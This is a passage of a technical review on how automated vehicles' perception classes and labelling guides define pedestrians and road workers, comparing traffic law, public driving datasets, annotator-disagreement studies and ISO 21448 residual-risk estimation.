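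Weeks before the vote, experts were still debating the definition of "other road user", a central term in the regulation. Sentient Futures wanted it to include animals. Other experts replied that an annex already lists animal behaviours in as much detail as those of pedestrians and cyclists, and some asked whether including animals would require a vehicle to respond to insects. They postponed the matter until July. The session reports mention pedestrians, cyclists and animals but not road workers, though the regulation may mention workers elsewhere.

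GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposal for the accompanying guidance that would interpret the term as any entity that uses "publicly accessible road infrastructure". The proposal distinguishes users who know the traffic rules from those who cannot be expected to respond predictably, such as children and animals. Road workers do not fit neatly into either group, because they know the rules but their work may make their movements hard to predict from those rules. It is also debatable whether a lane closed by cones is still publicly accessible, which is much the same question as whether it is "within a road". A company would be unwise to rely on a narrow reading of the term, and a regulator would probably not accept one.

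The EU's type-approval regulation for fully automated vehicles covers passenger and goods vehicles that operate in a predefined area, drive a fixed route between hubs or park themselves. Mori and colleagues note that drafts of such rules required vehicles to conform to existing law. If that requirement applies, national traffic codes such as the StVO determine much of how an automated vehicle must treat a road worker, regardless of which road users the vehicle regulations name.

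### Deriving classes from duties

Mori and colleagues use this link to traffic law to work out which classes a vehicle needs. Developers usually take their classes from public datasets, but the researchers found no clear connection between those classes and any legal or safety requirement. Their method builds a tree of classes in three steps.

The first step starts from a legal text, in this case the StVO, which was chosen arbitrarily as an example. It extracts from each rule what an ordinary car without special rights must do and which objects the rule mentions. For instance, the rule that vehicles must let pedestrians cross at a crossing gives the car a duty towards pedestrians. The rule also mentions the carriageway, which the car only has to perceive.

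For each kind of object x, the car has a set of duties towards it, D(x). Duties towards a general class also apply to more specific ones, so every duty towards vehicles applies to buses. Two kinds of object belong in the same legal class if D(a) = D(b), because the car has to behave identically towards both. Class a can stand above class b in the tree only if D(a) is a subset of D(b). The root has an empty set of duties and covers objects about which the law requires nothing. If a new class has several possible parents, the researchers look up the fines for ignoring the duties that separate it from each candidate and choose based on the most severe penalty.

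As a simplified example, suppose drivers' only duties towards pedestrians are to avoid hitting them (A) and to let them cross at crossings (C). If a traffic code gives drivers no other duty towards road workers, a worker's set is also {A, C}, and workers and pedestrians form one class. A flagger in California has the set {A, C, O}, where O is the duty to obey the flagger, and so belongs to a separate class below pedestrians. The exemptions in the Vienna Convention don't affect these classes, because they change what the worker may do but leave the duties towards the worker the same. They do matter for prediction, since a person who may lawfully stand in a traffic lane is more likely to be found there.

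The method would not handle the flagger well. Mori and colleagues leave out relations between objects and anything that can change over time, such as the colour of a traffic light, but a flagger has authority only while directing traffic, and only over particular streams of it. They acknowledge a similar difficulty with police officers, whose signals interact with lights and signs, and leave it to future work.

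The second step splits these classes further by how severe and how likely a collision would be. The researchers judge severity by whether a collision is likely to injure someone or only damage property, and likelihood by whether the object tends to behave erratically, as children and animals do. They place severity higher in the tree because a vehicle cannot avoid every collision.

In the third step, the researchers account for appearance by adding everyday names from the legal text and existing datasets. A tree and a wall may involve the same duties and danger, but they look clearly different to annotators and on camera, and a class containing both would be hard to label.

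Applied to the StVO, the first step produces 39 legal categories. The second adds only six, because the law already separates vulnerable road users from others in most respects. The third adds 55 names from the legal text and 25 from datasets. (The paper later gives totals of 49 legal and safety categories and 100 perceptual ones, which do not match these counts.)

Mori and colleagues conclude that current datasets differ substantially from their tree and do not sufficiently account for law and safety. The largest datasets they cite have 23 classes for detection, where annotators draw boxes around objects, and 66 for segmentation, where every pixel gets a class. Comparing these counts with the tree's probably exaggerates the mismatch, because about half of the legal categories are things that a car cannot collide with, such as locations, and annotators would not draw a box around a built-up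 area. The comparison also reveals little about who counts as a pedestrian, since two taxonomies can differ by dozens of classes and still classify the same people as pedestrians.

They found that most confusions between legal categories lead directly to a broken rule, and that a vehicle could safely fall back on a cautious guess in only two cases. "Pedestrian" is probably a safe default for the kneeling worker, but not for every person on foot. A vehicle that takes a flagger for a pedestrian may avoid hitting the flagger and still drive past a signal to stop.

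The tree is supported only by argument. Nobody has shown that a vehicle drives better with these classes, and the researchers do not know how similar the classes would be if they were based on another country's law.

### Person classes in four datasets

Public datasets are the easiest place to see how developers define people in practice, although companies may use finer classes for their own vehicles.

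Cityscapes, published in 2016, contains street scenes from 50 cities, most of them in Germany. To separate a "person" from a "rider", its documentation asks annotators to imagine that the human moves one metre and stops again. Someone who would walk that metre is a person, and someone who would use a device is a rider. People pushing a bicycle are persons. Wheelchair users are riders, and so are drivers of road-cleaning vehicles if they are directly visible. Annotators label drivers behind a window as part of the vehicle. Because the test considers only how people move, it is better suited to predicting motion than to assigning legal duties. It also easily classifies the kneeling worker as a person, since the worker would have to get up and walk.

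The 2019 EuroCity Persons dataset covers 31 cities in 12 European countries. It also divides people into pedestrians and riders, and labels each rider's vehicle as a bicycle, buggy, motorbike, scooter, tricycle or wheelchair, with no category for road machinery.

The Waymo Open Dataset has separate classes for pedestrians and cyclists. Its labelling specification counts people on kick scooters and skateboards as pedestrians, whereas they would be riders in Cityscapes. Annotators label a person pushing a bicycle as a pedestrian and leave the bicycle out of the bounding box. They do not label people inside vehicles.

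The nuScenes dataset, with 1,000 scenes from Boston and Singapore, is the most detailed of the four. Seven of its 23 classes are kinds of pedestrian, including adults, children, police officers and construction workers. The labelling instructions define a construction worker as a person whose main purpose in the scene is construction work. Police officers have their own class whether or not they are directing traffic, but flaggers have none, so a model cannot learn even from this dataset which workers drivers have to obey.

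The nuScenes detection benchmark, which researchers use to compare models, omits much of this detail. It has ten classes and merges adults, children, police officers and construction workers into "pedestrian". The merger makes sense for predicting injury, but a model could miss every construction worker and still find up to 96% of the "pedestrians", because construction workers account for only about 9,000 of the roughly 220,000 boxes in the merged class. Researchers could detect this failure by scoring construction workers separately with the dataset's full labels, but not from the benchmark's overall score.

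The benchmark's scoring code removes wheelchair users from the ground truth but does not appear to remove detections of them, so a model that correctly reports a person in a wheelchair as a pedestrian would be marked down for a false alarm, like the better model in the first section's imagined test.

Mori and colleagues point out that the usual detection metrics count a match only if the class is right and do not weight confusions by how serious they are. Mistaking a person for a pole lowers a model's score no more than mistaking a tree for a pole.

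### Five hard cases

The kneeling worker is easier to classify under these definitions than the running example suggests. All four datasets have a class that plainly fits a person on foot, and none requires the person to be "within a road", the phrase that caused the problem in Czarnecki and Salay's sample definition. Annotators may still overlook a low, half-hidden figure or hesitate over it, but the written class gives them little reason to. This weakens the second step of the argument for well-drafted guides, but not for a company guide that ties the class to a place, a posture or a vest.

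The definitions differ more for wheelchair users and workers on machines. California law treats wheelchair users as pedestrians, Cityscapes labels them as riders, and the nuScenes benchmark assigns them to no class. A developer who pools these datasets without reconciling their classes would train a model on contradictory labels for people whom the law mostly treats as pedestrians.

In the table, "probably" marks a case that the document does not name, so the answer depends on its general wording. The first row combines the Vienna Convention with the European agreement.

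| Definition | Kneeling worker | Flagger | Worker seated on a machine | Wheelchair user | Person pushing a bicycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vienna Convention | Not settled | Not settled; drivers must obey an "authorized official" | Driver | Pedestrian if self-propelled or at walking pace | Pedestrian |
| German StVO | Worker with separate rules | Worker; no binding signals under sections 36 and 36a | Driver, with special rights if the machine is marked | Pedestrian rules, or access to pedestrian areas at walking pace | Pedestrian |
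| California Vehicle Code | Probably pedestrian | Pedestrian whom drivers must obey | Probably driver | Pedestrian | Pedestrian |
| US fatal-crash records | Pedestrian | Pedestrian | Occupant of a working vehicle | Person on a personal conveyance | Pedestrian |
| nuScenes benchmark | Pedestrian, merged from construction worker | Probably the same | Probably part of the vehicle | Ignored | Pedestrian |
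| Cityscapes | Person | Person | Rider, or part of the vehicle if behind a window | Rider | Person |
| EuroCity Persons | Probably pedestrian | Probably pedestrian | No matching type | Rider | Probably pedestrian |
| Waymo Open Dataset | Probably pedestrian | Probably pedestrian | Probably no separate label | Probably pedestrian | Pedestrian |

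## Why annotators disagree about labels

Even when a dataset has a class that fits the kneeling worker, two annotators can label the same picture differently. One of them may have made a mistake. The picture may be too dark, or the worker too far away, for them to tell whether the shape in the lane is a person. Or both annotators may see the worker clearly but interpret the labelling guide differently.

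Each cause of disagreement needs its own remedy. Another camera frame or a lidar scan may reveal what a poor image hides. Comparing labels with the guide exposes mistakes but, as the second section explained, not gaps in the guide itself. Label ambiguity is the disagreement that remains because the image or the class definition does not determine the label, so it excludes mistakes.

### One foot on the ground

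Researchers often call faulty labels "label noise", which implies that every object has a true label that annotators sometimes miss. In *Ambiguous Annotations*, Schwirten, Scholz and colleagues object that the true label is not always observable. Some figures in their street scenes are so blurred or well hidden that nobody could tell from one image whether they are people, so even experts would disagree about them.

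Annotators can disagree about whether someone is a pedestrian or a rider even when the image is sharp. Labeling guides usually count people who walk or stand as pedestrians and people who ride something as riders, but a cyclist sitting on the saddle at a red light is neither walking nor riding. A common solution is to count anyone with at least one foot on the ground as a pedestrian.

That rule settles the definition, but annotators can apply it only if they can see the feet. If a parked car hides the feet, the guide needs another rule, which will have its own exceptions.

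Other guides use different rules. Under the Cityscapes test from the previous section, the waiting cyclist is a rider, because they would ride the next metre. Both rules are clear, so an annotator who applies one project's rule in another will make mistakes that a reviewer with the right guide can find.

Schwirten and colleagues are probably right that every guide leaves some cases out, but this explains little about any particular gap. Whether a foot touches the ground is a fine visual detail, while a guide can state in one sentence whether road workers count as pedestrians, as the *SearchAD* guide more or less does.

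Schwirten and colleagues recommend that developers look at the images their annotators disagree on to find out why they disagree. They suggest that the instructions may need work if the right label seems obvious. *Soiling detection for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2025) makes a similar distinction for images from dirty car cameras. Some labels were clear errors, while others were inconsistent because the classes had no sharp boundary, so annotators had marked the same scene as "transparent" once and "semi-transparent" another time. An expert corrected the errors and removed the inconsistencies in separate steps.

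### A score for disagreement

Schwirten and colleagues measure ambiguity by asking several annotators the same question about an object. Each answers yes, no or "can't tell". If n people answer, and n_yes, n_no and n_? are the numbers of each answer, the ambiguity of the object is

α = 1 − γ · 2 |n_yes / (n − n_?) − 1/2|, where γ = 1 − n_? / n.

The fraction inside the bars is the share of yes answers among people who gave a definite answer. Doubling its distance from one half gives 0 for an even split and 1 for a unanimous answer. The factor γ shrinks that value when many people are unsure. If nobody gives a definite answer, α is set to 1.

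Suppose that six annotators say yes, two say no and two are unsure. The share of yes answers is 6/8 = 0.75, which is 0.25 from one half, or 0.5 after doubling. With two of ten people unsure, γ is 0.8, so

α = 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6.

The formula simplifies to α = 1 − |n_yes − n_no| / n, which gives the same result, 1 − 4/10. One opposing answer therefore counts as much as two unsure ones. Nine yes answers and one no give an α of 0.2, and so do eight yes answers and two "can't tell".

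The score α depends heavily on the question annotators are asked. Ten annotators shown a sharp photograph of the kneeling worker would all say yes if asked whether the figure is a human being, so α would be 0. If they were asked whether the figure in the same photograph is a pedestrian, and the guide did not mention road workers, four might say yes and six no, which would give an α of 0.8.

### The EuroCity Persons experiment

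Schwirten and colleagues used the question about human beings to test whether ambiguous training data harms a pedestrian detector. They chose the EuroCity Persons dataset, whose published labels include no record of annotator disagreement. In *Garbage in, Garbage out*, the bachelor's thesis behind the experiment, Scholz (2024) explains how they worked around this gap.

Annotators answered questions about the labelled people in 6,000 training images, such as whether each was a human being, a reflection, a mannequin or a figure on a poster. Between five and ten people answered each question, with no more asked if the first five agreed. A neural network then learned to predict the answers to the "human being" question from the image, and estimated them for the other training images (about 24,000 in all) and for the test images. Most of the ambiguity scores are therefore estimates of what annotators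 would have said. Schwirten and colleagues call these estimates highly accurate, but they cite a manuscript that one of them co-wrote and that was unpublished at the time.

The detector was a Cascade R-CNN from Pedestron, a public collection of pedestrian detectors. The researchers used a lighter image-processing network so that training would take about four days. They trained one version on all the data and another without the people who scored 0.65 or higher, which removed 8.6% of the training samples. With ten annotators, this threshold would remove anyone for whom the numbers of yes and no answers differed by three or fewer, but would keep the person in the worked example, who scored 0.6.

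Scholz reports the errors of both versions on the full test set. The percentages follow from the counts.

| | Trained on all data | Trained without ambiguous people |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found | 18,352 | 17,701 |
| Pedestrians missed | 3,001 | 3,652 |
| False alarms | 2,929 | 1,982 |
| Precision | 86.2% | 89.9% |
| Recall | 85.9% | 82.9% |

False alarms fell by about a third, but the detector missed 651 more people, an increase of more than a fifth. On the benchmark's main measure, which averages the miss rate over several levels of false alarms, the second version did better except when the test included heavily occluded people. Recall fell most for occluded people.

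Annotators are more likely to disagree about hidden people. In almost half of the samples with scores near 0.79, the person was tagged as more than 80% hidden. Filtering out ambiguous samples therefore removes many of the examples from which a detector could learn to recognise partly hidden people.

The researchers also removed ambiguous people from the test set, using cutoffs of 0.65 and 0.5. Both versions then scored better, and at the stricter cutoff the version with less training data scored higher than the other even for occluded people. But that cutoff had removed most of the people this version had been worst at finding.

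Schwirten and colleagues describe the loss of recall as small and the overall result as an improvement. That seems fair for a benchmark, and fewer false alarms would also reduce needless braking. It is less convincing for a vehicle approaching roadworks, where cones, barriers and machines partly hide people. The researchers do warn that removing too much can leave the data unrepresentative, and they advise developers to inspect data before deleting it.

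Scholz also ran a smaller trial, and its results are a reason for caution. An outside company relabelled the 6,000 images, and Quality Match, the firm where he did his thesis, made three corrected and pruned versions of the new labels. The outside company's unpruned labels scored best for every group of people except the heavily occluded, for whom the original EuroCity labels scored best.

The main experiment tests the effect of poor images and hidden bodies, but it does not test unclear class boundaries, such as whether a road worker counts as a pedestrian. Annotators judged whether an object was human, so they would have disagreed very little about a clearly visible worker, however badly a guide defined "pedestrian".

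Schwirten and another author, Kondermann, also work for Quality Match, which sells data-quality services. Their paper recommends saving annotation costs by estimating ambiguity, a method that people at the company developed. Their numbers are still worth considering because they include the loss of recall, but an independent group should repeat the experiment.

Another of Scholz's experiments comes closer to changing a class definition. He added riders and distant groups of people to the pedestrian training data, after removing the most ambiguous samples. Recall rose in every category, by 0.3 points for clearly visible pedestrians and by more for occluded ones. Precision fell by one to five points. The benchmark ignores riders detected as pedestrians, so they did not cause this fall. A broader class may therefore help a detector find more people but also cause more false alarms. However,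 Scholz changed several things at once, and riders, unlike road workers, already had their own labels.

### Asking more annotators

Newer studies collect labels from many annotators and record their disagreement. If seven of eleven people call a figure a pedestrian and four call it a rider, the object gets a "soft label" of 64% pedestrian and 36% rider, whereas an ordinary dataset would record only "pedestrian".

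In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) had annotators label objects in four widely used datasets, including the driving datasets KITTI and Cityscapes. The annotators marked every object that might belong to a class, then drew a box around each one. At least eleven people then chose a class for each object.

Missing boxes were more common than wrong classes. In Cityscapes, missing boxes equalled 8.4% of the original number of labels, and wrong classes 0.1%. For KITTI the figures were 57.4% and 2.6%, though many of the missing objects were tiny or lay in regions deliberately ignored in KITTI. Among objects at least 40 pixels high with at least 80% agreement on the class, KITTI had 961 missing boxes and 479 wrong classes.

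Class definitions may matter more than this suggests, because the comparison can only find errors on which the new annotators differ from the old ones. If both groups misread a vague definition in the same way, the comparison misses the error. A definition can also lead to a missing box, since an annotator who thinks that a road worker is not a pedestrian may not draw one.

Extra annotators helped much more with missing objects than with classes. In Cityscapes, the share of unlabelled objects fell from 11.1% to 3.8%. Experts who checked a sample of class labels found that 2.4% of the original labels and 3.9% of the new ones were wrong, which is not a statistically significant difference. More votes can correct one annotator's slip, but they help less when annotators share a misunderstanding. These small samples don't show why the class errors remained.

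Annotation tools can also hide disagreement. Penquitt and colleagues found that annotators tended to accept a proposed class when shown one. The effect was nearly 17 percentage points for kitchen objects and about 6 points in Cityscapes, but absent in KITTI. If a tool fills in "pedestrian" beforehand, annotators could therefore agree on the label even when the class is doubtful.

Disagreements about street scenes often arise because the image doesn't show the object clearly. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025), an earlier study by several of the same researchers, rechecked the pedestrians in KITTI and traced low agreement to distance, poor light and crowds in which people hide one another. *MicroVision* (2026), a dataset of pedestrians, cyclists and e-scooter riders, has similar results. It measures agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if two annotators agree only as often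 as chance predicts and 1 if they always agree. For pedestrians, kappa was 0.79 when the figures were small and about 0.94 when they were medium-sized or large. Annotators with a workable definition can apparently agree on most people they can see properly.

### Training on the disagreement

Soft labels could help a detector's probabilities better reflect uncertainty about doubtful figures, but the gains so far are modest. Penquitt and colleagues found that the uncertainty in standard detectors' outputs is quite different from that of people. They measured the distance between a detector's probabilities and the human soft labels on a scale where 0 means identical. For objects the detectors located correctly in COCO, a dataset of everyday photographs, the distance was between 0.26 and 0.63, compared with about 0.1 between separate rounds of human answers. Preliminary training on soft labels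 brought the detectors only slightly closer to the human labels, which the researchers attribute to training methods designed for single labels.

Better methods may increase these gains, but they would not fix an unclear definition. A detector trained on a soft label of 0.4 learns the same split as from the conflicting labels in the first section's calculation, so a cut-off of 0.5 would still discard the detection of the worker.

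The number also means something different when the definition causes the split. For a dark smudge at the roadside, 0.4 means there may be no person there, whereas for a kneeling worker in daylight it means 40% of annotators read the guide one way, although all of them know a person is in the lane. A planner that receives only the number cannot distinguish the two cases and might treat a plainly visible person as a doubtful detection.

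### Finer classes and vague names

*BhopalMLS* (2026), a lidar dataset of roads and buildings in Bhopal, India, provides a clear recent example of disagreement caused by definitions. Researchers compared the labels from separate survey passes over the same places. The labels agreed for 93.4% of the data with 12 broad classes, 82.2% with 21 classes, and 76.8% with 62.

Part of this fall comes from splitting classes, which can lower agreement but never raise it. Two labels that agree on a narrow class such as "commercial building" also agree on the broader class "building". Some classes also had no good boundary. Agreement for "ground" was only 38.0%, because unpaved ground in Bhopal often merges into the carriageway. For "fencing" it was 64.3%, because a boundary wall can be both a fence and part of a building. The researchers call these two classes "genuinely ambiguous rather than mislabelled".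 The confusion between ground and road would also affect any definition of a pedestrian that depends on where the road ends, such as Czarnecki and Salay's.

Models also tended to score lower on the classes that people labelled less consistently, with a rank correlation of 0.77 over ten classes of fixed objects. Inconsistent labels may harm training, or some things may be hard for both people and machines. The result fits both explanations equally well, and ten classes are too few to tell which is right. The comparison is also only a proxy for disagreement between annotators, as the researchers acknowledge.

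Automatic labelling does not remove the problem, because the software works from class names that people have chosen. *Auto-Labeling Data for Object Detection* (2025) tested several such systems and found that some never labelled the class "rider" in a driving dataset, however low the researchers set the confidence threshold. The researchers suspect that the name is too ambiguous, but they did not test this by trying a clearer one. If they are right, a vague class name caused the missing labels, as step 2 of the report's argument predicts.

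### What developers say about their guides

Interviews with developers contain more about unclear definitions than the experiments do. Between December 2021 and April 2022, a Swedish research group interviewed 19 people from three carmakers, a supplier and an annotation firm. Their paper, *Automotive Perception Software Development* (Heyn, Habibullah and colleagues, 2023), reports that one interviewee's team had seen the class given to the same type of object change from one image to the next, because hundreds of annotators had interpreted the specification differently. The interviewee considered this a bigger problem than boxes a few pixels off.

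Workshop participants then voted on the most important annotation problems. Consistency came first with 16% of the votes, and pixel precision got none. But participants cast only 31 votes on annotation, so consistency got about five, while several other problems got four each.

*Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues, 2023) analysed the same interviews for problems with specifications. One interviewee's annotators had to mark whether other vehicles were in the car's own lane, and got confused when the car was changing lanes. Other interviewees could estimate how accurate the software had to be but could not work out from this how precise the labels should be. One of them said that with so many translations between teams, "it is easy for things to get lost somewhere".

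For *RE for AI in Practice*, Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues (2025) held 19 interviews with 20 experts from six companies and four research institutes in Europe. Problems with edge cases, meaning rare or ambiguous scenes that ordinary instructions do not cover, came up in 16 interviews. The paper gives uncertainty about whether a construction worker is a pedestrian as an example of a vague definition. Such definitions, according to the paper, create blind spots in the labels, raise error rates and make models less reliable.

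This sentence comes from people who study how companies label data, so it is good evidence that the running example is realistic. It is only weak evidence of how common the doubt is, because the researchers do not attribute the example to any interviewee. They also do not describe a model that failed because of it.

The companion study *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025) also draws on 19 interviews with 20 experts and sorts annotation errors into 18 kinds. The researchers presented it at a conference in April 2026 as *Data Annotation Errors in AI-Enabled Perception*.

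| Group | Kinds of annotation error |
|---|---|
| Completeness | Missing attributes; no feedback loop; privacy and compliance omissions; missing edge cases; selection bias; poorly synchronised sensors |
| Accuracy | Wrong class; faulty bounding box; wrong level of detail; insufficient guidance; bias |
| Consistency | Disagreement between annotators; ambiguous instructions; annotators who do not know the purpose; poor hand-offs between teams; too little review and logging; lack of common standards; labels that do not line up across sensors |

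The list mixes errors with their causes. If an annotator mislabels the kneeling worker because the guide doesn't cover that situation, the error could count as a wrong class, insufficient guidance, ambiguous instructions or a missing edge case. The list is therefore more useful as a checklist than as a way to count errors. Four industry experts who reviewed it took a similar view, and one compared it to the catalogues of failure modes that safety engineers use.

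The researchers also dropped any problem that came up three times or fewer, so the 18 kinds are the ones that experts mention most. A rare but deadly kind of error could be missing.

Several of the interviewees' examples concern people on the road. One interviewee recalled doubts over whether a pedestrian on a scooter was "relevant" and needed a label, and said the guide never strictly defined which pedestrians were relevant. Another pointed out that nobody can write explicit guidelines for scenarios they don't know about.

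### What interviews can show about cause

The interviews show that developers know of inconsistent class definitions and consider them harmful. They also describe a plausible cause, which is that a carmaker's requirements pass through several companies and reach the annotators incomplete or altered. An experiment with a finished dataset would probably not have revealed this cause.

The interviews cannot show how much harm a vague definition does. An engineer may blame poor labels for a poor model when the cause was too little data or a weak detector. The number of interviews that mention a problem doesn't measure how many labels it affects. Saeeda and colleagues report high agreement in how they coded the transcripts, but this only means that they understood the interviewees in the same way. They call for quantitative studies that relate each kind of error to model performance.

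The Swedish interviews and the newer ones are also less independent than they look. The researchers Knauss and Horkoff worked on both projects, and employees of Kognic, a Swedish annotation company, co-wrote papers from each. Kognic benefits if carmakers take annotation seriously. Still, the interviewees included both buyers and suppliers of annotation, and their complaints are specific enough to be believable.

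None of the studies above directly tested whether an unclear definition leads to a worse detector. The evidence for this link comes from the mathematics of training, related experiments and practitioners' reports. Such a test would not be hard to design. Two groups of annotators would label the same images, one using a guide that does not mention road workers and the other using the same guide with a sentence that includes them. Researchers would then train the same detector on each set of labels and count the workers it misses, using a separate record of where people stood.

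### How long a guide should be

Adding rules to a guide in response to these reports can make it too long for annotators to use well. One interviewee in Saeeda and colleagues' first study said a company can't have "very concise guidelines and, at the same time, cover all the details". In the companion study, a perception expert at an annotation supplier complained that annotators "should not have to read 140 pages to understand the guidelines". Schwirten and colleagues expect annotators to forget some of the rules once a guide grows too long.

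It is easy to find cases that a guide doesn't cover, such as the waiting cyclist and the road worker. Long guides plausibly cause mistakes, especially where annotators are poorly paid and under time pressure, but the evidence for this is weaker. It comes from testimony, and none of these studies compared a short guide with a long one.

Length is also a poor measure of how much effort a rule takes. A sentence that counts road workers as pedestrians is easy to remember and resolves many cases, while a page on how to judge a half-hidden foot resolves few. A company could rank possible rules by the harm a wrong label might do, which would probably put the road-worker rule near the top. *A Data Annotation Requirements Representation and Specification (DARS)* (2025) similarly aims to have clients and annotators agree on boundaries, such as the one between pedestrians and e-scooter riders, before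 labelling starts.

Knowing the purpose of a class can help annotators with cases that no rule covers. An interviewee in the companion study said that annotators often feel they would do better if they knew what the data would be used to train. Someone who knows that the "pedestrian" class is meant to keep a car from hitting people will very likely mark a kneeling worker, even if the guide mentions only walking and standing. But if the class is meant to help predict how people cross a street, the annotator might reasonably leave the worker out.

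Some practitioners recommend "atomic" labels, which record one simple fact at a time. Annotators would note that a figure is a person, is kneeling and wears a high-visibility vest, and engineers would decide later which combinations count as pedestrians. The engineers could change that decision without relabelling any images. However, annotators have to answer more questions about each object, and the extra work multiplies when several people must answer each question. The method also works only if the facts are simpler to judge than the class. "Is this a person?" usually is, but "Is this person within a road?" can divide annotators as much as asking whether the figure is a pedestrian.

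## Known scenarios, unknown scenarios and residual risk

ISO 21448 sorts the scenarios a vehicle could meet into four areas, depending on whether they lead to hazardous behaviour and whether the developers have identified them:

| Area | Identified by developers | Hazardous | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | The car gives way to an adult on a crossing in daylight. |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | Tests have shown that the car does not brake for a person in reflective strips at night. |
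| 3 | No | Yes | The detector ignores a worker kneeling in an open lane, and nobody has noticed. |
| 4 | No | No | Someone crosses in a mascot costume that no engineer thought of, and the car brakes anyway. |

*Resolving Confusion of Unknowns in Autonomous Vehicles* (Madala and Do, 2021) summarises the standard's goal as enlarging Area 1 and shrinking Areas 2 and 3. The areas help a company plan its work, but it can't use them to measure how much is left, because nobody can count unidentified scenarios.

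### How scenarios change areas

Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, go through the work the standard requires clause by clause. Engineers first list the hazardous behaviours the specified system could show, and set aside those that harm nobody or that people can generally control. They then search for functional insufficiencies and the conditions that trigger them. Each hazardous scenario they find moves from Area 3 to Area 2. It moves to Area 1 if they improve the design so that the car can handle it. They can also restrict the function, for example by keeping the car off roads with lane closures.

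*A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026) states that verification deals with the known scenarios in Area 2 and validation with the unknown scenarios in Area 3. For known scenarios, engineers test the sensors, the planning software and the whole vehicle. For unknown scenarios, the standard recommends exploring real roads and running long fleet tests. After release, the company has to monitor its vehicles in the field and check whether its estimate of the remaining risk was accurate.

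Scenarios can also return to Area 3 when a system is changed. Betschinske and colleagues warn that even small changes can alter a system's behaviour considerably. An update that improves the recognition of cones could bring back an old failure to detect people beside them, and the scenario would remain in Area 3 until someone noticed the failure.

Hodge and colleagues search for unknown scenarios in simulation. One language model writes scenarios from the system's requirements and a description of its environment, and a second model criticises them. After each simulation, the program either varies a scenario that caused trouble or tries something new. Their scenarios concern robots that navigate around obstacles, so the results may not carry over to cars and people. Simulation does have an advantage for the kneeling worker, because the simulator records the worker's position whatever class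 the labelling guide assigns. The method's weakness is its dependence on the requirements and the environment description. If neither mentions roadworks, the first model may still include them, but nothing in the documents prompts it to.

Putze and colleagues quote the standard's two conditions for judging safety achievable. The residual risk must be below the acceptance criteria, and no known scenario may pose an "unreasonable risk for specific road users". The second condition could protect road workers, who are so few that their injuries would hardly change an overall average. But it applies only to known scenarios, and a company whose documents omit road workers may not have identified any scenarios that involve them.

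### Unknown to whom?

Madala and Do argue that "unknown" needs an owner. Engineers, the vehicle and a machine-learning model inside it can each lack different information. They use "unknown unknown" for something outside an agent's knowledge that the agent has not identified. An "unknown known" is something that the agent has the knowledge to recognise but has overlooked, often because it did not draw an inference from what it knew. Their examples mostly involve pedestrians:

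| | Unknown known | Unknown unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers | They know that people differ in appearance but assume that the detector works for everyone. | A pedestrian wears a reflective costume, which no one on the team has come across. |
| Vehicle | The lidar detects a pedestrian, but the software gives priority to the camera, which missed them. | Snow falls in a region where the developers did not prepare the vehicle for it. |
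| Model | It detects a pedestrian in one image and misses the same person in the next. | Its training data contain nobody in a certain type of clothing. |

A model "knows" things only figuratively, but the table helps engineers see where the missing information might be. Madala and Do support it only with an invented example of a car in a busy city. They also seem to contradict themselves, writing that anything the engineers don't know about remains unknown to the vehicle and the model, but then that models often handle inputs nobody trained them on. The second claim seems closer to the truth. A detector may well recognise a kneeling worker whom no engineer thought of, which would put the scenario in Area 4.

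ISO 21448 describes a skateboarder whom detection algorithms ignore for moving too fast, and *PCICF* presents the case as an example of an unknown hazardous scenario. The engineers surely know that skateboarders exist and move faster than walkers, but they have failed to infer that a detector trained on walkers may treat high speed as a sign that something is not a pedestrian. This is an unknown known if they understood the detector well enough to work it out, and an unknown unknown if they had no idea that it relied on speed. Relative to the model's training data, the skateboarder is an unknown unknown, because nobody in the data moved that fast. The vehicle's radar and lidar may still have registered the skateboarder.

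Engineers know about road workers too. If their class list omits road workers, probably nobody thought of roadworks when defining a pedestrian. Madala and Do also count omissions made on purpose, to reduce a project's scope, as unknown knowns. That seems a poor name for a deliberate decision, and a company that records the decision can at least test its consequences.

For the model, the kneeling worker doesn't fit well as either a known or an unknown scenario. The model's training data included images of such workers, but without labels, so the model may never have detected one correctly.

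When a test car drives past a skateboarder, annotators will probably mark a person, and comparing their labels with the detector's output will show the miss. If the annotators leave a kneeling worker unmarked, the comparison will not reveal that the detector missed the worker too, and the company can record the same hazardous scenario a hundred times without identifying it. More test driving moves such a scenario out of Area 3 only if something other than the labels reveals the problem, such as the safety driver having to brake.

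Madala and Do suggest that engineers from varied backgrounds and regions would overlook less. For this case, a company could ask a road-maintenance crew to read the class list.

### Estimating the risk that remains

A company can't list its unknown scenarios, but it can estimate how often they cause problems. ISO 21448 calls the tolerable level of risk an "acceptance criterion" and the value a company uses to argue that it meets this level a "validation target". In the standard's worked example, an automatic emergency braking system should not brake needlessly more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. If all drivers together cover M kilometres a year and have A such collisions, the average distance between collisions is M/A, and the system must average at least that distance between needless braking events. Putze and colleagues found that the clauses on risk also allow a purely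 qualitative assessment, so a company does not have to calculate these figures.

Suppose that hazardous events occur at an average rate of λ per kilometre. If they follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for rare independent events, the probability of seeing none in d kilometres is e^(−λd). A fleet drives 30 million km without an event. The highest rate that is still compatible with this result, at 95% confidence, satisfies

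e^(−λd) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05) / d ≈ 3 / d = 3 / 30,000,000 km,

or one event per 10 million km. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true rate were higher than that, a fleet would have less than a 5% chance of covering 30 million km without an event.

The required distance depends heavily on the chosen confidence level, and also on the statistical method. Betschinske and colleagues report that the standard's own example uses 67% confidence, for which about 11 million km would be enough. At 99%, the fleet would need 46 million km. The standard sets no minimum confidence level. Bayesian methods start from a "prior", an assumption about which rates are plausible, and update it with the data. A flat prior, which gives all rates equal weight, again leads to 30 million km. The Jeffreys prior, also common, gives more weight to low rates and requires only about 19 million km, although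 the fleet has then provided less evidence. Betschinske and colleagues advise companies to use the flat prior unless they can justify a different one.

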